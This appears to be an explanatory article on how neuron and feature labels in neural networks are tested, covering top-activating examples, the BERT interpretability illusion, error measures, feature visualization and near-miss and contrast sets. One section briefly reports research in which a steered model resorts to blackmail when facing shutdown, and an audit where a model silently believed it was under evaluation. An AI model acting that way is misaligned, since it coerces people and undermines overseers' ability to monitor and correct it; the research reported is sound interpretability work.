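# Near-miss and contrast stimuli as evidence for neuron and feature labels

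## What does a label on a neuron or feature claim?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way have no names. Researchers pick one of the many thousands of numbers computed on each input, find out which inputs make it large, and label it with a short phrase such as "Arabic script", "days of the week" or "reasoning". Other people then rely on the label to explain an answer, watch for dangerous reasoning, or change how the model behaves.

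A label is a phrase attached to a neuron or feature, which many papers call an explanation or a description. Checking a label is harder than writing one. The usual evidence is a list of inputs on which the neuron or feature activates strongly. More demanding tests use inputs chosen to challenge the label, such as near misses, which closely resemble instances of the concept but lack it, and contrast sets, which are groups of inputs that differ from one another in controlled ways. Before any such test can count for or against a label, someone has to specify what the label means as a statement about the network.

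### Units, and where their labels come from

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any single number that a network computes from its input. The unit's activation is the value of that number on a particular input.

The simplest unit that researchers label is a neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, most of the neurons they label are in the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers. Each neuron combines the numbers arriving at its layer into one number, using fixed weights and a nonlinear function. A direction is a weighted sum of many neurons, and its value is high when those neurons are active in a particular proportion. Researchers often find directions by training a probe, a simple linear classifier that learns to distinguish inputs that contain a concept from inputs that don't.

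Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came in because neurons looked like a muddle. Many neurons fire on several unrelated concepts, which makes them polysemantic. The most famous one belonged to an image model and responded to the faces of cats and also to the fronts of cars, as Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls. The standard explanation, superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to double up. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

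$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at some layer, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation. Nearly every feature has zero activation on any given input. Researchers hope that each $f_i$ tracks one concept, whereas a neuron tracks several.

In autumn 2026 several researchers began to reconsider neurons as units to label. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early examples. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main role. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that most neurons in a related model have either a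 single role or one role that far outweighs the rest in its effects. If they are right, researchers can work with neurons directly and skip the SAE, but they would still have to write labels, in much the same way as they do for features.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal research notes from the AI company's interpretability team, describes the standard method for interpreting a feature, which is to look at the snippets of text that activate it most. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the unit's activation on every token (a word or a piece of one), and keeps the excerpts with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. A person or a language model then reads them and writes down what they have in common. The automated version scales well, and in 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons of an older model,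 GPT-2 XL.

### Four claims in one phrase

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested one of those GPT-4 labels, "days of the week", on new sentences. The neuron activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which mentions no day.

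Is the label wrong? That depends on which of four things one takes it to mean.

The label could mean that the neuron fires *only* on days of the week, so if it fires, a day is present. The Philadelphia sentence counts against this claim, but the Thursday sentence does not, because even a neuron that fired only on "Wednesday" would meet the condition.

The label could also mean that the neuron fires on *all* days of the week, so if it doesn't fire on a word, that word isn't a day. Failing to fire on "Thursday" would then count against the label, but firing on "Philadelphia" would not. Even a neuron that fired on every word would fit the label in this sense.

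A label can also include a claim about *degree*. Activations are numbers, and for a concept such as anger, one would naturally expect fury to give a higher value than mild irritation. For Wednesdays, it is hard to say what a higher degree would be. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng include degree in their account of a label's purpose, which is to give people an approximation of the function from input to activation. Cammarata's Titanic neuron activates weakly on stories of voyages in general, and on steam engines and other technology of the period. The label "the Titanic" therefore describes its strong activations well and its weak ones badly. "Things close to the Titanic", read as a matter of degree, would fit both.

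The same neuron shows that "fires" means little without a threshold, a stated value that the activation must exceed. Raising the threshold usually removes activations that don't fit the label, along with some that do. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at zero. That works for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons never go far below zero, but less well for many newer models, whose neurons can take large negative values that also matter. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their range and below the 3rd. Such a neuron may need a separate label for each end of its range.

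The remaining claim is that the model *uses* the unit when it does something that involves the concept. Researchers distinguish between concepts that a network encodes, meaning that one could read them off the activations, and concepts that it uses, meaning that later layers act on them and the output depends on them. The first three claims concern only encoding.

Anthropic's notes contain an example of the gap. When asked what colour grass is and told to answer in one word, a model activates two features that look alike (both from a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of an SAE). Both fire on the same token of the question, have top-activating examples from computer code that deals with the colour green, and directly promote green-related words in the output. When the researchers suppressed Feature B, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing Feature A had no effect. But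 Feature A feeds other features that write hexadecimal colour codes, so the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead. Suppressing Feature A then changed the answer from the correct 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Saying that a model uses a unit therefore always means that it uses the unit for some task, and a unit that has no effect on one task can change the answer in another.

The team also tested how well top-activating examples alone predict how the model uses a feature. It assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group changed the model's answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, that feature scored 0.457. The team chose the features in each group for their resemblance, so the figure does not describe features in general,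 but it does show that two features can get the same label by the standard method and differ in what they do.

A unit's effect sometimes needs a different description from the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label, written to describe when this neuron activates, does not mention John. The label may still describe the inputs fairly, but it would be wrong to read it as a description of the neuron's effect.

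### "All and only", written as a formula

Huang and colleagues combine the "all" claim and the "only" claim into one statement that an experiment can test. They let a label $E$ stand for a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$, which contains every string that refers to something the label covers. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003" the set includes "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002". Take a unit $a$ in some model and a collection $Q$ of test inputs. The claim is then:

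$$\text{for every } q \in Q:\quad a(q) > 0 \ \text{ if and only if } \ q \in [\![E]\!]$$

The "if" half requires the unit to fire on everything in the set, and the "only if" half requires it not to fire on anything else.

A label about years has to be read as a claim about strings that refer to years, because a language model receives only strings. The set of these strings is infinite, since there is always another way to refer to 2001. Experimenters can therefore test only a finite sample, and Huang and colleagues point out that it matters exactly which strings the sample includes.

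The choice of strings outside the set matters just as much. To illustrate the idea, the paper tests the years label with the four years plus "pizza" and "$5.75". A unit that fires on every four-digit year from 1066 to 2050 would pass this test without error, although the label would be badly wrong. Adding "1999" and "2004" would reveal the error. These additions make $Q$ harder but leave the formula unchanged.

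The formula leaves out two of the four claims, degree and use. It omits degree because it counts every activation above zero the same, and use because it does not include the model's output. Huang and colleagues test use separately, with interchange interventions. They give a unit the value it has on a second input and check whether the output changes as the label predicts. If a unit carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

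### Counting the errors

On a large test set, few units would fire on every input that contains the concept and on no others, so researchers count errors. If we treat the unit as a detector of the concept, a false positive is an input that lacks the concept but makes the unit fire, and a false negative is an input that contains the concept but doesn't.

Suppose someone tests a "days of the week" neuron on 1,000 sentences, of which 100 mention a day. The numbers are invented.

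| | Day mentioned | No day mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 60 | 20 (false positives) | 80 |
| Neuron silent | 40 (false negatives) | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is how often the unit fires when the input contains the concept, here 60 times out of 100, or 0.60. Precision is how often the input contains the concept when the unit fires, here 60 times out of 80, or 0.75. The "all" claim requires a sensitivity of 1, and the "only" claim requires a precision of 1.

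Precision also depends on the mix of test sentences. If the tester had used 9,000 sentences without a day instead of 900, and the neuron had misfired at the same rate, there would have been 200 false positives. Precision would have fallen to 60 out of 260, or 0.23, even though the neuron and its sensitivity were unchanged. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what kinds of sentences without the concept were tested, and in what proportions.

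Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use a toy case to show how bad labels affect precision and sensitivity. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. The right label, "pet", scores 1 on both measures. "Animal" is too broad, which lowers sensitivity to 0.5, but precision is still 1 because every image that makes the neuron fire shows an animal. "Dog" is too narrow, which lowers precision to 0.67 and leaves sensitivity at 1. A tester who measures only precision therefore has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal".

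The original papers report these figures under the opposite names, because many researchers treat the label as the predictor and the unit's firing as the fact to predict. Huang and colleagues do this, and so do Oikarinen, Yan and Weng in NeuronEval, a framework that describes the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in one notation.

| Quantity | Unit as detector | Huang and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues (NeuronEval) |
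|---|---|---|---|
| Of the inputs on which the unit fires, the share with the concept | Precision | Recall | Recall |
| Of the inputs with the concept, the share on which the unit fires | Sensitivity | Precision | Precision |
| Concept present, unit silent | False negative | Type I error | False positive |
| Concept absent, unit fires | False positive | Type II error | False negative |

Both conventions are valid, but mixing them up reverses the meaning of a result. Huang and colleagues report a "precision" of 0.64 and a "recall" of 0.50 for some of GPT-4's most confident labels. In detector terms, these are a sensitivity of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. Measures that treat the two errors alike have the same value under both conventions. Two examples are the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, and intersection over union, which is the number of inputs with both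 the concept and the firing divided by the number with at least one of them.

### What people do with labels in 2026

How much each kind of error matters depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choose neurons using their top-activating passages and automated labels, then use them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally do better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For this task, low sensitivity means missed harm and low precision means false alarms, but it hardly matters whether the model itself uses the neuron.

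What a label claims matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know why a model misbehaved. Anthropic researchers examined several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that all seemed to be about desperation. In their test scenario, an AI assistant faces shutdown and has the means to blackmail the person responsible, but the model normally refuses to do so. The researchers steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations. One feature made the model resort to blackmail and the others had no effect, although the top-activating examples gave little reason to tell them apart.

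Newer tools describe a whole set of activations in words, rather than labeling one unit at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward faithful text, each sentence raises the same questions as a label on a neuron.

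Those questions now matter in practice. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on what they write. Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that turn internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

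## Why can the top-activating examples mislead?

Most labels begin as a guess from a list of top-activating examples. The best-known warning about such lists comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers picked neurons at random and read the sentences that activated each one most. Each neuron's sentences usually had an obvious pattern in common. When the researchers switched to a different body of text, the top sentences for the same neurons again shared obvious patterns, but different ones.

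### Neuron 221

For each sentence, the researchers took the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at the special marker that opens every input, and treated each number as a neuron. The MLP neurons of more recent work differ in having a value at every token. The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: 164,246 from Quora, a site where people post questions; 58,645 from a question-answering dataset that draws on Wikipedia; 203,736 from Wikipedia as a whole; and 198,085 from online novels.

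The top sentences for neuron 221 differed by dataset. On Quora, they asked what a song means, for example "Angel" by Eric Clapton or "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. A reader who saw only those sentences might label the neuron "song titles". In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks in June 2006 about a new stadium for Everton football club, or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, somebody took an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

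To find out how common this was, the team ran a partly blind test. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences and recorded any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random.

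| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Picked by chance | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random ones. But a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets, so a label based on one dataset would often have failed on another.

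The result for random directions is more troubling. Their weights are set by chance, so nobody expects them to stand for anything, yet their top sentences had a pattern as often as those of neurons. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that someone has found a meaningful unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the image classifier GoogLeNet, reports that random directions often seem interpretable there too, though less often than single neurons.

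The top-activating sentences for a direction can show different patterns in different datasets, partly because the datasets have little in common. A simple linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's 768 numbers. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region of the space in each dataset. Merging the datasets would not have solved the problem. In 62 percent of the comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top-ten activations didn't overlap. In those cases, a merged top ten would have contained no sentences from the lower-scoring dataset and would have hidden its pattern.

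That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that sentences on similar subjects lie close together in BERT's activations. The ten sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other even if nothing about their subject increases steadily along the direction. The team compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more where annotators had seen a pattern (a mean score of 0.026) than where they hadn't (0.010). Both scores are tiny on a scale that runs to 1, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the illusion it accounts for.

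Outliers also contributed. The 1 percent of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the rest filled 48 percent of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric turned up for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the team left out the furthest 1 percent, or even 10 percent. The researchers also attribute the illusion partly to the annotators, who sometimes saw patterns that weren't there.

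BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. Researchers found evidence of them by sorting each dataset's sentences into fifths by activation and counting common words in each fifth. Within a single dataset, the word's count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, which is far more than chance would produce across all four but far less than the share in any single dataset.

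### Since BERT

BERT is an old model, and the experiment used one set of activations per sentence. The researchers suggested repeating it with token-level activations and with other models.

Later work has found neurons that could easily produce the same illusion. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone with only Korean text would label it "Korean", and someone with only scientific papers would label it "citations". They responded to this problem by replacing neurons with SAE features. They also say a description of when a feature fires should make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial examples that researchers write to test it.

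Top-activating examples may be less misleading for some neurons than for others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote one specific next word. The inputs that activated them most came from at least two of the collections that make up The Pile, a large mixed dataset, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. If the Goodfire researchers are right that most neurons in a current model have one dominant role, neurons with several unrelated meanings should be less common in that model.

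There is less evidence for SAE features. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on a version of BERT that sorts news articles by topic, and asked five doctoral students who work on interpretability to explore its features. The students could not make clear sense of some features, and found others hard to interpret because the text snippets shown gave too little context. None of these studies repeats the four-dataset comparison, so they don't show how often an SAE feature seems to change its meaning from one body of text to another.

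### Where the errors come from

The BERT result mixes several errors, and a researcher has to guard against each of them differently.

Sometimes the dataset lacks the inputs needed to tell two labels apart. All three Quora sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues print for neuron 221 contain a song title in doubled quotation marks. The neuron could be responding to songs or to the punctuation, and the paper reports that several other neurons activated most on nested quotation marks. Distinguishing the two labels would take a question about a song without the quotation marks, and a question with doubled quotation marks around something other than a song. If Quora users rarely write such questions, both labels fit the data equally well, however much of Quora one searches.

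A related mistake is to confuse what activates a neuron with something that usually appears alongside it. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet. An image that the authors synthesised to activate one neuron strongly showed eyes and downward-curving edges, so the neuron seemed to detect the top of a dog's head. When they synthesised several images and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly fit a fur label, and one of them was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Photographs of dogs nearly always show both heads and fur, so a page of them would fit either label. Contrast images that show one without the other directly test which label fits better.

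Top-activating examples also leave out a feature's weaker activations. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens and a researcher reads 20 excerpts, the label rests on 0.2 percent of the cases. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a hard cutoff can distort the picture of a unit because it treats only the inputs above it as valid evidence. The Titanic neuron, for example, activates more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. The label "the Titanic" describes only its strongest activations, and reading more examples from the top would not correct it.

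Top examples also contain no information about false negatives, because a researcher who selects inputs on which the unit fired never sees the ones on which it should have fired but didn't. Suppose a dataset mentions days of the week 5,000 times, and a neuron fires on 12 of those mentions and on nothing else. Its top ten examples would all fit the label "days of the week", but its sensitivity would be only 0.0024. The neuron that activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" is a real example of this problem, though two sentences are too few to estimate its sensitivity.

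SAE features cause similar problems in practice. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that lets people type in their own text to see whether a feature activates. Some students who tried it found features whose behaviour was hard to reproduce with test cases. Even a snippet copied from the feature's own examples may give different activations, because words outside the snippet contributed to the original ones. Such a failure is therefore not always a false negative, but the short excerpts people use to label features can leave out part of the cause.

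Finally, people often see patterns in random examples. In the BERT experiment, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. An average annotator working alone would have found one in about a third of them. Annotators also varied considerably. One recorded 23 patterns across 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns across 25. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) compares inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, which can reinforce whatever the researcher already believes. Automated labelling doesn't remove the problem if the prompt assumes there is a pattern to find. For example, one prompt in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of visual SAE features, instructs the labelling model to infer the property that the highlighted regions consistently show.

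### Images made to order

Instead of searching a dataset, vision researchers can synthesise the "optimal" input. They start from random noise, calculate how each pixel would have to change to raise the unit's activation, adjust the image slightly and repeat. *Feature Visualization* argues that this separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside the causes. A photograph of a dog has eyes, fur and a lawn in it whether or not they matter to the unit, but nothing in the optimisation favours adding a lawn that doesn't raise the activation.

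In practice, unconstrained optimization produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit but has no recognizable content. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour smoother or more natural images. Stronger constraints make the images look more like real inputs, but they also bring back the misleading correlations that weak constraints avoid. Searching a dataset is the extreme case, since it allows only images that are already in the dataset.

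Even a perfect optimiser can return an image that misrepresents the unit. Leavitt and Morcos retell an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to Gaussian noise, the kind of random speckle that looks like television static. Suppose its activation rises with the probability density of the image under the noise distribution. If $x$ lists how far each of the $d$ pixels is from mid-grey, in units of the noise's standard deviation, the logarithm of that density is

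$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

This is highest when every pixel is exactly mid-grey, so the optimal image is a plain grey square. Nearly all actual noise images are far from that square, at a distance $\lVert x \rVert$ close to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Anyone who saw the grey square would label the neuron "blank images", which look nothing like static.

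A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, several runs produced face-like images, but the image with the clearest face did not have the highest activation.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images help people more than ordinary top examples, using units in GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92 percent of the time with natural references and 82 percent with synthetic ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. They also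 answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the natural images. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that earlier researchers had picked for their clarity gave only slightly better results than random ones.

Top-activating photographs, which the team had intended as a baseline, performed best by a wide margin. But the test was easy by design. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range, so a rough idea of the concept was enough to choose between them. The team mentions the criticism that extreme images can miss a feature that activates the unit to only, say, 70 percent of its maximum, but their test doesn't address it.

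*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much the same team, used a more demanding task. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. This is closer to what labelling requires, because participants must know which part of the picture matters, such as a dog's eye or its whole face.

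The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers, plus two of the authors as experts. With synthetic references the crowdworkers scored about 67 percent, and with natural images or mixtures between 66 and 67 percent. Without any references they scored 60 percent, presumably because some squares covered an obviously important object. Nine top examples, natural or synthetic, therefore raised the score by about seven percentage points. The two experiments differ in their units and participants, so subtracting one score from the other would be misleading. Still, people who can easily pick out a unit's top-activating photographs seem to have only a vague idea of what in those photographs activates it.

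Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether synthetic images reflect how a network handles real ones. Researchers can build networks whose visualisations are unrelated to what the units do on natural images. The more pressing question is whether visualisations also mislead in networks that nobody has tampered with.

The test used the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class. A good synthetic image for "cat" should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The team measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. In the middle layers, for example, the activations for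 a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for photographs of pizzas as to those for photographs of cats. The low scores extend into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, so the odd low-level texture of synthetic images doesn't seem to fully explain them.

The same paper proves a limit on what anyone can learn from extremes. Suppose you know the inputs on which a unit's activation $f$ is highest and lowest, and the two values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. You could predict the midpoint for every other input, and you would never be wrong by more than half the range. That is a useless prediction, but no method of using the two extreme inputs can guarantee a better one. Whatever method you choose to get a prediction $\hat f$, there is some function with exactly the same extremes for which

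$$\max_x \, \lvert f(x) - \hat f(x) \rvert \ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

No method can guarantee a correct answer even to the cruder question of whether a new input's activation is nearer to the top or the bottom of its range. Both results hold for neural networks in general, and even for much more constrained functions, such as those that only increase. Reliable predictions are possible under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is a straight line in a single variable.

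People could score 82 percent despite the theorem because the theorem concerns guarantees in the worst case, while the experiment measured average success on real units, with photographs from the two extremes. Real networks are evidently more regular than the worst case, but the extremes alone can't show how regular a particular unit is. The same reasoning applies to natural top examples, since ten inputs with their activations determine a function only at those ten points.

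### Why researchers still start at the top

High activations are a good place to start. In an SAE, feature $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction of the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues define $d_i$ as a vector of length 1, so the size of the contribution equals the feature's activation. A feature at 8 adds a vector eight times as long as the same feature at 1. A label that is right about the highest activations is therefore right about the cases in which the feature contributes most. Goodfire's finding that neurons exert most of their influence at the two ends of their range also supports starting with high activations.

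However, a stronger activation doesn't always change the output more. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports an experiment that masked different ranges of activation in image classifiers, one range at a time. Masking the highest activations shifted the predictions about as much as masking other ranges did, which suggests the networks didn't rely on the highest activations alone. Strong activations could still matter more individually if weak ones are far more numerous. Either way, a researcher who wants to explain a model's overall behaviour needs to check whether its highest activations matter most, rather than assume it.

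Strong activations may also help researchers choose which units to examine. In *From What to How* (2025), a study of the vision-language model CLIP, components with higher activations on their top five images tended to be easier to interpret. But the study scored interpretability from each component's 20 most activating images, so a component could score well and still have another meaning at lower activations.

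The strongest argument for using top-activating examples is that one pass over a dataset finds them for every unit in a model at once, which is how OpenAI's team could label hundreds of thousands of neurons. They are an excellent source of hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos recommend using intuition this way, as a starting point for claims that an experiment could refute, and Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to explore but not to confirm. Problems arise when researchers use the same ten examples both to suggest a label and to support it.

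### Sampling the whole range

The obvious fix is to look at weaker activations too. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) tested this idea on a small image classifier that they had deliberately biased. They trained it to distinguish white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60 percent of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, so position indicated the shape.

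The researchers then ranked images by the activation of the output neuron for "square". The top six were all rather large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Anyone labelling the neuron from these would have written "large squares" and missed the bias. Next they took six random images from the point where the activation changes sign. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Position had evidently raised the activation for the other shapes and lowered it for the squares that weren't on the left.

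Test accuracy would not have exposed the bias either, because at this level of bias the classifier did slightly better on unbiased test images than one trained without the bias. O'Mahony and colleagues then retrained classifiers on mid-range images from two standard benchmarks, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and Waterbirds, which made the models less reliant on such shortcuts.

This demonstration is neat, but it has two limitations. First, six images is a very small sample, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Second, zero has a special meaning for a classifier's output neuron, because images that score near it are hard for the network to classify. The middle of an SAE feature's range may not be informative in the same way.

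Some current labelling methods already sample more widely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the language model that writes the labels receives up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations, so at most a third of its examples come from the very top. *From Activation to Intervention* includes a prompt for identifying the property that consistently separates high-activation images from the low-activation images paired with them. Excluding properties common to both groups rules out some of the patterns that any small set of images will share.

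Zhou and colleagues would do away with the cutoff altogether. When high activations are rare, most of the inputs above any threshold lie only just above it, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. They propose weighting inputs smoothly by their activation $s(x)$. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, they draw examples from

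$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

With smooth weighting, a larger $\beta$ favours stronger activations but never excludes an image. In a toy example with two-dimensional data, smooth weighting and a hard cutoff were set to give the same average activation, and that target was then raised slightly. At the highest target tested, the increase shifted the distribution of examples by 0.035 with the cutoff and by 0.019 with smooth weighting, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Applying the idea to features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, involves generating images with a diffusion model, which takes much more work than sorting a dataset.

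Examining examples all the way down to a neuron's lowest activations is probably not worthwhile. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* labels several activation ranges of each neuron separately, and the lowest range tends to get labels such as "sky or blue" that are nearly the same for most neurons. These activations look like background, and a label broad enough to cover them would not describe any particular neuron.

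Sampling across the activation range doesn't fix all of these errors either. Dog heads and fur occur together at moderate activations as well as high ones, so the samples still don't show whether the unit responds to one or both. Samples from the nonzero part of the range also exclude any mentions of Thursday on which the unit failed to fire. To find those, a researcher has to choose inputs that contain the concept, regardless of whether the unit fires on them.

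## What does a near miss show that a random example does not?

AI researchers were choosing examples that almost fit a concept long before anyone labelled units in neural networks. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), presented a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from a few scenes of children's building blocks. Scenes that weren't arches mattered as much as those that were, but only if they were close to being arches.

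### The arch

A learner who has seen one arch, made of two upright blocks with a third lying across the top, gains little from being told that a tower of cubes isn't an arch. The tower differs from the arch in several ways, and any of them could be the reason. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) gives this tower as an example of a far miss. Its example of a near miss is a roof on two pillars with no space between them. This differs from the arch only in lacking the gap, so the learner can tell that the gap matters.

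*Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how the program used near misses to learn what an arch requires. It turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". When the teacher presented the touching pillars as a non-arch, the program compared the two networks, found the extra contact and marked contact as forbidden. The next non-arch lacked the support relations, so the program marked support as required. The last scene was a genuine arch with a wedge on top, which showed that the top need not be a brick. The program then widened its description of the top to "prism", the smallest available class that contained both shapes.

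In a 2010 lecture at MIT, Winston asked his students to imagine a Martian who has never seen an arch. Seeing a single arch would give the Martian a general idea of which properties might matter, but wouldn't show which ones actually do. Anyone who labels a unit from its top-activating examples is in much the same position.

Near misses work best when they differ from the concept in exactly one respect, because more distant examples leave more differences to sort through. In *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier that distinguishes facial expressions of pain from those of disgust. They found that contrasting a pained face with the most similar disgusted faces gave shorter explanations than contrasting it with dissimilar ones.

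Whether a near miss differs from an example in only one way depends on how the two are represented. Winston's teacher had to know how the program represented a concept internally, which *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) lists among the system's limitations. Researchers studying a neural network are still trying to discover its internal representation. "Monday" and "monday" differ by one letter to a reader, but they may reach a language model as different tokens. Because researchers can't be sure that the network receives only one difference, it is safer to test each property with several near misses.

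### Contrast sets and edited reviews

Linguists use the same logic with minimal pairs. "Pat" and "bat" differ by one sound and have different meanings, which shows that the difference between those sounds matters in the language. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from pairs to sets and used it to test language models.

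Gardner and colleagues worried that ordinary test questions share the quirks of the training questions. In one well-known dataset, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when it does. A model can use that pattern to score well on a test set that shares it, without understanding either sentence. More questions from the same source wouldn't help, so they made small changes by hand to existing test questions, usually changing the right answer. For a picture-and-caption task, they took a true caption about two similarly coloured chow dogs and changed "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats".

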